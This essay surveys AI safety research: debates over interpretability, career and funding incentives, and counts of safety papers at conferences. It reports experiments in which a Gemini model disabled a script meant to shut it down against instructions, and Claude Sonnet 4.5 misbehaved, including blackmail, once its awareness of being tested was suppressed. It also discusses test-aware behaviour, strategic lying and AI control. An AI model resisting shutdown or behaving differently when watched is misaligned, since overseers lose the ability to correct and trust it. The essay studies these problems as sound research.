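Nanda had already given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed a programme for the whole field based on this view. Nanda's team write that they made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster had they judged their work by proxy tasks rather than reconstruction scores.

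Under the programme, a team starts with a goal that matters for making powerful AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. It then looks for a proxy task on today's models, one where success would convince the team that it had moved closer to the goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, including just asking the model, and builds something elaborate only if those fail. Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity can do so for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and must then show that they can predict or change something.

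One of the team's projects shows why simple methods come first. A Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its task or obey, and changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time. The researchers did not need to examine the model's internals, as Segerie would have predicted.

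Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 points the other way. When researchers suppressed that awareness, the model's measured rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8%. Interpretability researchers had exposed a problem that ordinary testing missed, although their method was very simple and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it. The result could be misleading if the intervention itself pushed the model towards misbehaviour, but Nanda's team doubt that it did.

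The Sonnet project is the team's main example of the pragmatic approach, but it didn't begin with a proxy task. According to the team, the Anthropic researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was talking to real users. Many of the changes they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't reveal any blackmail. If their proxy task had been to stop the model from mentioning tests, they could have ended their search too early. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, finds objective tasks useful for a final check but not during the research, and worries about focusing on them too much.

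Nanda's team warn that a lie detector which catches only models that openly think "I should lie now" could score extremely well and still miss any model that lies strategically. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without serving the goal, and to change the task when that happens. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone whose paper depends on the task.

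### Does scoring displace understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that pragmatic interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then compete with people who don't. The projects that survive are those that beat simple methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay compares this to keeping two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a safety measure, and says that in practice people stop looking at the first.

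Its example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The developers admit that the descriptions can include thoughts that aren't there, and that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to which part of a description. Someone using the method to monitor an AI might get useful warnings, but couldn't claim to understand the AI.

The worry is reasonable, but the essay gives no example of a project that was producing real understanding and was abandoned because a simple method did better. In the sparse autoencoder episode, the measure of understanding was itself the problem, because the reconstruction score rose without researchers learning much about the model. Nanda's team also allow tasks that test understanding, such as giving a model a hidden goal and seeing whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. That task was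 imperfect too, because researchers could make a lot of progress by searching the model's training documents for suspicious ones.

Ngo objected to the programme for the same reasons he had objected to Segerie, and thought that expecting a payoff within ten years made the problem worse. He worried that some pragmatic work would end up as evidence to show politicians and company leaders, without making the models any better aligned.

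Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher, replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo answered that he wasn't claiming everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought people need to be attempting something principled for their contribution to be reliably good, and that interpretability and agent foundations were almost the only fields that qualified. The two disagree more about whether to trust many modest improvements than about whether interpretability researchers should test their ideas.

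Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called it an awkward time for the field, with its successes growing while outsiders remained dismissive. Nanda's team accept that undirected research sometimes produces the biggest discoveries and want part of the field to do it, but they expect researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

### The ambitious alternative

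Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to Nanda's team four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He wants the field to keep trying to understand networks fully, and compares the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works, without knowing when the fix will stop working. An alignment method that works for unknown reasons is most likely to fail on a future AI that differs from today's. Full understanding would also help where we can learn little from behaviour, for example if a model were hiding its intentions.

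Gao also supports measurement. He wants researchers to identify the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, remove everything else, and see whether the behaviour survives. Versions of this test vary in strictness. The strictest devised so far give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so people use weaker ones. Gao thinks the field should gradually move to stricter tests, but he sees an incentive problem, because a result on a stricter test may look no more impressive than an old one.

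In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words). Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it still left out much of the network. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. But the group does this by training new models that are easier to understand, rather than by explaining existing ones. Gao guesses that the methods could extend to existing models.

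A commenter on Gao's essay thought full understanding was unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. In 2023, one of Segerie's readers had estimated how long a full explanation would be. He supposed that an explanation of a trillion-parameter model could be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model, or at least 100 million words long. He didn't expect anyone to read it all, but any randomly chosen part would have to make sense, and explanations at the time worked only on cherry-picked parts. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the payoff would justify trying.

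*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between the two camps and agrees with the pragmatists that research has to connect with how models actually behave. Gao and Nanda disagree less than the camps' labels suggest. Both want feedback from experiments and distrust the scores that were popular in 2024, but Nanda asks whether a method helps with a task people care about today, while Gao asks whether the explanation is complete.

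### Has interpretability made AI more capable?

Ngo's electricity argument applies to harmful uses too. If nobody can foresee what understanding will make possible, there is no guarantee that it will help safety more than capabilities. A commenter on the DeepMind programme said that curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until recently, and so helped create the danger.

Segerie claimed in 2023 that interpretability was already helping capabilities, because research on induction heads had led to better model designs. He based this on a remark by Peter Barnett, another safety researcher, who knew of only two papers that had used interpretability to improve language models, both from one lab within a few months. Barnett thought that most advances, apart from scaling up, came from tinkering with designs and keeping whatever worked. He added that tinkering gets more expensive as models grow,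 so developers may look to interpretability for ideas.

Segerie's other example is weaker. Interpretability researchers can read off a model's provisional answer before it has finished processing, and he noted that engineers had used a very similar idea to make models run faster. But the engineers' paper doesn't cite the interpretability work, so they may have thought of the idea themselves. Two papers from one lab show that interpretability can contribute to capabilities, but not that it has contributed much, and neither example shows how much later the gain would have come without interpretability.

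Some people now pursue the connection on purpose. *Intentional Design*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a plan to use interpretability to steer how models train. Goodfire believes this could completely change the way people build AI, and says it will do the work responsibly. Better control over what a model learns could help alignment a great deal, but any developer would also want it to make a better product. The essay describes the plans of a firm with a commercial interest, so it is evidence of where effort is going, not of results.

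The negative results on sparse autoencoders are mildly reassuring about this risk, because a tool that performs worse than a linear probe on practical tasks is unlikely to give capabilities researchers much of an advantage. But if the pragmatic programme succeeds, its methods will by design be simple, inexpensive to run and better than the alternatives on some task, and people outside safety will adopt them. The risk that the work advances capabilities therefore grows with its usefulness, as it did with RLHF.

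### Choosing problems and exposing weak work

The best evidence that a benchmark can steer research is the DeepMind team's account of 2024, which is first-hand and self-critical. But the team chose sparse autoencoders because it hoped they would let it read any model, and adopted the rebuilding score later, to compare autoencoders. In image robustness, too, the surprising discovery came before the benchmarks. The students in Segerie's examples crowded into interpretability when it had few benchmarks. These cases suggest that benchmarks influence which version of a problem people work on more than which problem they choose. This drift is hard to notice, because researchers can keep giving their original reason for a project while they improve something else.

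The evidence is stronger that benchmarks expose weak work. A linear probe's score of 0.999 ended much of the speculation about what sparse autoencoders should be able to do. The fixed limit on pixel changes let Carlini and others show that published defences didn't work, and researchers who defend chatbots have no comparable tool. The correction to sparse autoencoders came quickly, about a year after DeepMind's team made them a priority.

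Much depends on whether a benchmark lets different kinds of methods compete. Only autoencoders can be scored on autoencoder reconstruction error, so a simpler method could never win on that measure, but any method can be tested on detecting harmful intent. A funder who asked in early 2024 what the simpler alternative was and how it scored would have been asking for the comparison that Smith and colleagues published a year later.

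That question would help less with Gao's research, which aims for an explanation that a plain classifier doesn't provide. His strictest tests apply to any method, but every method scores zero, so they can't yet help anyone choose between projects. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more highly, which means rewarding people for publishing results that look worse than their predecessors'.

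## How publication, careers and funding pull researchers

Gao's proposal to reward rigour would work only if reviewers, employers and funders went along with it, because researchers who follow his advice still have to get their papers accepted, fund their next project and eventually find a job.

### Papers and posts

Top machine-learning conferences typically accept about a quarter of submissions, so authors who need a paper accepted have good reason to choose projects whose results can be scored. There is less evidence that this incentive affects safety researchers in particular, partly because many of them skip conferences. MATS, a training programme, surveyed its early alumni in 2024 and found that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45%).

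One reason to skip conferences is that they are slow. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But the influence of researchers who post online may come to depend on likes instead of conference acceptances. One MATS alumnus with about ten project ideas planned to start with the quick, tractable ones, especially those that would contribute to other people's work and not just earn upvotes.

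AI companies filter papers before submission. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers mostly for how they would look. He said people who expected a refusal wondered why they should put time into the project at all. A former researcher there also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but outsiders would find it hard to see whether researchers were being discouraged, because projects that are never started don't produce rejected papers.

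### University posts

University hiring used to pull people away from alignment. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics until recently dismissed it as "very fringe", and young researchers need those academics' good opinion to get tenure. Now students are keen on it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that academics take up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. Career incentives can therefore also pull people towards safety topics, or at least towards the fashionable ones.

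Tenure should protect unfashionable work, since a tenured professor can spend ten years on one problem. A commenter arguing with Wentworth about public funding credited France's many secure, state-funded posts for its success in mathematics, where by their own count it has won 13 of 66 Fields medals. Wentworth would rather have no funding than government funding. He expects politicians to defer to the recognised experts, and a flood of projects that are alignment research in name only to determine who those experts are. Another participant pointed out that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI. That seems a good reason not to expect the French result to carry over to alignment, though it doesn't show that secure posts would do harm.

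### Pay, status and Kulveit's account

According to Transformer, the average stipend for a computer science PhD is roughly a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI. The best first-hand account of what it costs to resist this pull comes from Jan Kulveit, who works in the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague and commented on *What just happened?*

At its first retreat, in early 2023, the group discussed at length why language models were weak at long tasks. Its members thought that models lacked a scratchpad for working through problems, as people do on paper, and that developers would obviously want to build harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went on to study the theory of agents composed of other agents. Kulveit says they got almost no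 credit for this. If the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding.

The account of the group's money troubles is first-hand, but their cause is partly a guess, because theory groups struggle for money whether or not they withhold work. A reader who looked up the records found that the group had received around $2 million, and Kulveit said that its funding has increased since 2026 and that it is growing reasonably fast. Other researchers had also published work on scratchpads and step-by-step prompting by 2022, so some of what the group held back was already public. Withholding work may have hurt the group more than it slowed anyone else down.

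Kulveit also argued that people cite Daniel Kokotajlo as a model of integrity because he joined OpenAI, left on principle and used his standing as a former insider to warn about AI. If Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted and never joined, Kulveit said, he would have had trouble getting noticed.

### Could a community reward restraint?

One commenter thought Kulveit's account left out the desire to survive. He said he could very likely earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but he wants not to die "a lot more than a few million dollars". Kulveit doubted that most people can keep this up for long. He thinks they either drift into beliefs that suit their incentives or suppress every other motive out of fear, which he considers unhealthy and bad for conceptual research. He would rather change the incentives than rely on sacrifice.

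Ngo replied that communities that do give credit for steps not taken, and notice when people turn down job offers, will be more effective in the long run. He is content for such a community to stay small and leave out anyone who can't sustain the sacrifice. But he conceded that the wider community has taken little notice of Ben Hoffman, an early critic he considers close to the ideal. He also said that readers should be more sceptical of him because he recommends sacrifice while having earned money and prestige at OpenAI.

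Crediting researchers for holding back dangerous ideas is difficult in practice because anyone can claim to have done it. One suggestion was to publish a hash of each idea, a short code computed from its text. Once the idea was public, the author could reveal the text, and anyone could check that it matched the code. A reader who had considered doing this said that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, which isn't worth the time if you don't plan to use the idea. Others disagreed about whether the idea or the engineering is the hard part. Kulveit thinks it is difficult to assign credit for inaction.

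Another participant suggested giving negative credit for harmful work, much as a government taxes pollution. This avoids the problem of proving inaction, since published work is public. But it would require people to agree on which work was harmful, and they still disagree about RLHF after several years of debate.

### Short grants and fellowships

A fellowship that lasts a few months needs a project that can be finished in that time. One commenter on Ngo's post blamed small grants and training programmes for weak work on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. The commenter said junior researchers felt they had to start building something "on Day 3". They should instead have spent six weeks reading about why Redwood Research, which pioneered the approach, thought it was worthwhile, the commenter argued, and another two writing proposals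 for experiments that companies could run.

That comes to eight weeks, about as long as the uninterrupted research period one MATS alumnus remembers. A fellow who followed the advice would probably understand the theory of impact much better but finish with nothing to show the next employer. The commenter suspected mentors would welcome such a request more than juniors expect. If that is right, mentors could tell juniors so in advance.

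When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 30 cited a stronger résumé, nearly as many as the 32 who cited research or technical skill. Professional connections were cited by 24 and a mentor's reference by 21. In the 2024 survey, one alumnus had found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. These responses don't measure how many projects people chose because they were quick.

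### What it costs to move a scientist

The economist Kyle Myers directly measured how money influences medical research. Myers (2016) explains in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* that policymakers seldom assign scientists a topic. They change the incentives instead, so the important question is how strongly scientists respond.

Myers used calls for research on specified topics from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with grant data from 2002 to 2009. The American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* describes his method. For each scientist and call, he measured how much of the terminology in the call's objectives also appeared in the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. He then looked at who applied. Scientists prefer calls close to their own work, and they also prefer more money, so he could estimate from their choices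 how much extra money makes up for a worse fit. His model also allowed for competition, because a call is less attractive to a scientist who expects strong rivals.

Getting scientists to change research direction is expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a working paper in which Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a difference he calls qualitatively small, takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Together, these figures imply an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), still finds large switching costs but adds that targeted grants may more than pay for themselves by attracting more productive scientists.

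The dollar figure probably doesn't transfer to AI safety, partly because an NIH grant pays for research while a company salary goes to the researcher. A biologist who changes topic may also need new methods and equipment, whereas someone who trains models for a safety team can use the same skills on a product team. Moving a machine-learning engineer from safety to capabilities may therefore be cheap, while moving the same engineer to an abstract problem in alignment theory may be very expensive. If so, funders who want more work on Wentworth's hard problems will have to pay well above the usual rate or recruit people whose work is already close to those problems. Newcomers should be the easiest to steer because they have no specialism to abandon, which is also an assumption of the selection model.

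### Where MATS alumni go

Training programmes could advance AI capabilities by preparing people for jobs at AI companies. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

That 1.4% is one of 72 respondents. The response rate was 46%, so about 85 of roughly 157 alumni didn't answer. If one in five of those had gone into capabilities, the true share would be over 11%. MATS originally reported 7%, then removed people who hadn't finished the programme in the period covered or had answered late. Including two of the late answers gives 3 of 74, or 4.1%. The jobs are also hard to classify. MATS lists one of the three alumni as working on pretraining at Anthropic (the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text), another as combining alignment with pretraining there,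 and the third as helping startups meant to improve AI safety.

Other counts are higher. Someone from MATS has put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at eight to one, which means about 11% of those two groups combined work in capabilities. A quick count of more than 600 alumni and current fellows of nine programmes put about 4.5% at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, but it was made without a formal definition of safety work.

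The 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that engaged and successful people were much more likely to answer. Across the nine cohorts it tabulates, about 81% reported a link to a frontier AI company and 95% to an AI safety organisation, so at least three-quarters reported both. The figures don't separate safety jobs at a company from capabilities jobs. If Ngo is right that the two kinds of work have merged at these companies, the 81% matters most.

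Defenders of such programmes say that some leakage into capabilities work is acceptable. In one made-up example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 new people to each side, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the example counts every researcher equally, and two people on a leading company's pretraining team may do more to speed up AI than two hundred average capabilities researchers. It also credits the programme with all 500 safety researchers, some of whom would have entered the field without it.

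### Epoch and Mechanize

In April 2025 three people from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, announced a company, Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces and tests in which AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. They aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible, estimated the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year, and did not mention risk. The move required little retraining, since Epoch builds benchmarks and Mechanize sells similar tests for training AI agents.

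Critics felt betrayed because safety-minded donors had supported Epoch. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that people on social media also questioned Epoch's integrity. But Epoch had never promised to slow AI down. At its launch, it said it would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, which are useful to people on every side. One forum commenter made the more precise complaint that Epoch was raising money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, so donors may have paid for work by people whose views had changed in the meantime.

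In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit called the reasoning of Matthew Barnett and his co-founders a fine example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and find clever justifications. He cited Barnett's 2023 account of why a bad outcome wasn't inevitable and how people might prevent it, for instance by using AI for forecasting and coordination, and said the founders had forgotten these arguments by 2025. Barnett replied that his views on various empirical and moral questions had changed.

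Some evidence supports Barnett's version. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he lists several reasons for optimism, including doubts about the treacherous turn (the idea that an AI will behave well until it is strong enough to stop), and says that he spends significant time arguing against AI risk. Commenters on the launch also recalled that the founders had expressed scepticism for a while beforehand. But a person who expects to profit from automation might start doubting its dangers before founding a company.

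Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, also became more sceptical, but he stayed. He said he had co-founded Epoch to get evidence about AI and its risks. He attributed his change of view to how society had reacted to AI, what he learned by taking part in risk evaluations, and AI unfolding more gradually than he had expected. He had chances to join major AI companies but thought Epoch's work was better for the world. Since he moved in the same direction without taking a better-paid job, the founders' new beliefs don't need a financial explanation. He had incentives too, though. OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, and Sevilla openly said that he wanted his older relatives to live to benefit from AI.

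### Would more contact with universities help?

Transformer's article on insularity raises the opposite of the usual worry, that the field is too closed. It describes one that trains its own researchers, publishes on its own forum and depends on a few donors. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism does not appear to serve the outlet's financial interests.

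According to the article, some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks attributes the surge of interest in the field to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, compare it to studies of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers hoping to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. If these critics are right, safety researchers are also drawn towards alarming results. Universities would not reward this tendency, and more outside review would correct it.

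Outside review would probably improve the evidence in many safety papers, but it is less likely to stop drift. The image-robustness papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised came from a thoroughly academic field, and reviewers mostly ask whether a result is true and new. Review has also got worse in machine learning, where overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because people who talk only to colleagues are unlikely to hear that a step in their theory of impact is wrong.

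### Incentives or a change of mind?

Asking researchers about their motives won't settle this, because on Kulveit's account they sincerely hold the new belief. Comparing people who saw the same evidence but faced different incentives would be more informative.

One way to test whether working at an AI company changes safety researchers' views is to follow job applicants. Suppose a company ranks 400 of them and hires the top 200, and the people just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical. If those just hired are much more relaxed about speeding up AI a year later than those just rejected, the job changed their minds. The reason might be real evidence they saw at work, so the study would also have to survey them between accepting the offer and starting the job. A change during that period can't come from anything they learned inside the company. MATS could run a similar comparison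 to measure its own effects, since about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 cohort, an automated score decided who reached the final stage, and about 120 received offers.

Sudden changes in funding offer another test of whether money influences what researchers work on. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety lost a large source of money for reasons unrelated to research. If people who lost grants changed topics much more than people with other funders, money was steering them. Honest changes of mind should also go in both directions, with some people becoming more worried and taking pay cuts, as the researchers who left AI companies for small non-profits did.

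The written record is usually the only evidence of why a particular person's views changed. Someone who has honestly changed her mind should be able to say which of her old arguments failed and what evidence refuted them, ideally before the new job was available. Barnett's general statement that his views changed doesn't include such an explanation for the arguments Kulveit raised, though he may have given one elsewhere in the many posts that Kulveit admits he mostly missed.

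## What share of safety papers addresses catastrophic risk?

Researchers' reasons for choosing a project are hard to check, but their papers are public, and several people have counted them. The counts matter because, if the selection argument is right, the share of safety work aimed at catastrophic risk will fall as the field grows. Measuring that share means deciding which papers to include, which are safety research, and which address catastrophic risk. Reasonable people decide differently, and their estimates for a single set of conference papers can range from about 5% to about 62%.

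### A count of 55,794 conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't taken place yet. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, defined as work on advanced models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which included everything else. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored it on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addressed safety.

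The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to only 1.5% in 2023, then to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The team calls the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes fuzzy, and has published its rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
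| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
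| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

### Where to draw the line

A strict count takes only the topics that deal directly with a possible catastrophe, or with a model that works against the people in charge of it. These are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like a biological weapon, along with scheming, control, biorisk and model organisms. (Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.)

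55 + 34 + 9 + 3 + 5 = 106 papers, and 106 / 2,328 = 4.6%

The best reason to limit the strict count to these topics is that their connection to catastrophe hardly needs a theory of impact to explain it. But the count leaves out agent foundations, although worries about superintelligence drove much of the early work in that area. Including the 27 agent foundations papers brings the share to 5.7%. Each paper also has only one topic label, so the strict count may miss a paper that uses interpretability to catch a scheming model.

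A middle count also includes monitoring and scalable oversight, because people would need them to supervise an AI they can't trust or whose work they can't judge.

106 + 53 + 164 = 323 papers, and 323 / 2,328 = 13.9%

Some readers will object to counting all 164 papers on scalable oversight because, as Ren and colleagues complained, researchers now use that term for some work that mostly gets better answers out of models.

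A broad count adds interpretability and alignment training.

323 + 657 + 457 = 1,437 papers, and 1,437 / 2,328 = 61.7%

Several plans for avoiding catastrophe depend on these two topics. Marks's plan relies on alignment training to make each generation of models trustworthy enough to help with the next, and Gao hopes that fully understanding a network would reveal any hidden intentions. But a paper on either topic may have nothing to do with those plans. Red-teaming and safeguards could also count, since a jailbreak could help somebody build a weapon, and including them raises the share to 82.6%.

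The share depends mostly on how many interpretability and alignment training papers are counted as addressing catastrophic risk, because these two topics make up nearly half of all safety papers. Each tenth of them that is counted adds about 111 papers, or 4.8 percentage points, which is more than the five strict topics combined. Segerie would count very few of the interpretability papers, and Nanda's team would count more. Two people who give very different shares may therefore disagree only about whether interpretability is likely to help.

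The team could have settled this by scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but chose not to because it had observed that language models judge this poorly and that even people sometimes disagree. The 2,328 papers can therefore include some with only a vague connection to any realistic danger. The seven-point score doesn't settle the question either, because a paper can be entirely about safety and have no bearing on catastrophe.

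### A second count of nearly the same papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 40,885 came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, compared with 41,114 in the other count for the same years. The rest came from another general AI conference, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. The study's rule for safety papers was somewhat stricter than the other count's, because safety had to be at least an equal goal of the paper. The study found 2,182 safety papers, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

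Their list of topics is almost the same, so the strict, middle and broad counts are easy to repeat.

| Topics included | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: dangerous capabilities, scheming, control, biorisk, model organisms | 106 (4.6%) | 31 (1.4%) |
| Middle: also monitoring and scalable oversight | 323 (13.9%) | 162 (7.4%) |
| Broad: also interpretability and alignment training | 1,437 (61.7%) | 1,321 (60.5%) |

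The broad shares are nearly identical, but the strict share is three times as large in one count as in the other. One possible reason is that Silva and Oduro had a separate topic for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness. Its 91 papers may include some that the other team would have called dangerous-capability evaluations.

The other possible reason is that Silva and Oduro left out 2026, the year that 43% of the safety papers in the other count date from. If the two classifiers agreed about every earlier paper, at most 31 of the 106 strict papers could come from 2020–2025, and at most nine from 2019, which had only nine safety papers. At least 66 would then come from 2026, or about 7% of that year's safety papers, compared with roughly 2% for 2020–2025. The share of work tied directly to catastrophe would have tripled, the opposite of what the selection argument would lead us to expect.

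The classifiers probably don't agree that well, so the real rise may be smaller. But a rise fits the team's remark that dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring appeared "essentially from zero" in recent years, whereas adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022.

Both teams used DeepSeek models and very similar definitions, so the similarity of their broad shares is weaker confirmation than it looks. Silva and Oduro also checked their labels against Gemma, a model from a different developer. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. Most papers passed the second test, however, so much of that agreement could be chance. Corrected for chance, it was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One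 author reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's label 73% of the time.

### Should safety mean more than catastrophe?

Unlike the people who worry about drift, Silva and Oduro object to the usual definition of safety, which they took from AI companies' safety frameworks. They think it is too narrow because it leaves out harms that AI already does to Black people and other groups. In their sample, 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

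They concede that their rules produced part of this result, since they classified papers on social bias as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. So they also looked at vocabulary, regardless of how papers were classified. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described the harm in safety terms. This is good evidence that the two literatures are separate, though it doesn't show that one word should cover both.

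Silva and Oduro are also struck by how few papers deal with catastrophe. They count 28, or 1.3%, because they exclude papers on model organisms, and conclude that the risks the field publicly cites to justify itself are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. Wentworth wants very different things from safety research than they do, but agrees that the field publishes little on these risks.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a milder case for a wide definition of safety. They warn that equating safety with existential risk could shut out researchers who come to the subject from other directions, mislead the public about what safety involves, and lead people who doubt the existential risk to resist safety measures. To find out what safety researchers study, they searched two academic databases in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI or machine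 learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following up the citations of 11 influential works added 117.

They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't state a clear need for safe algorithms, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383. When they sorted these into eight kinds of risk, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer systems.

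Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms helped produce this result. A search for "robust" returns many papers on handling noisy data, and statisticians used the word long before anyone talked about AI safety. Screening for motive removes some of these papers but can't add work that was never peer reviewed, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out forums such as LessWrong. They also searched before safety research grew sharply at the main conferences in 2024.

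Still, they are right that people were working on safe AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh says a credible agenda should keep considering unlikely catastrophes but give priority to risks that researchers can already measure and reduce. Wentworth would say this leads to streetlighting, but it is a reasonable policy for someone who thinks catastrophe is improbable.

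The field has no single purpose, so it is hard to accuse all of it of drifting, but a particular group can still drift from its own aims. A donor who gives money to prevent catastrophe can ask how much of it goes to that, whatever other people mean by safety. Headline figures can mislead such a donor. Safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026, but the strict topics account for only 0.2% of all papers accepted since 2019.

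There is little published evidence that the two camps will settle the argument soon. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that the two literatures were 83.1% insular. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that 95.4% of papers in the two fields don't engage with the other field at all.

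### Why other counts disagree

The largest figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. A later page, ETO's *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

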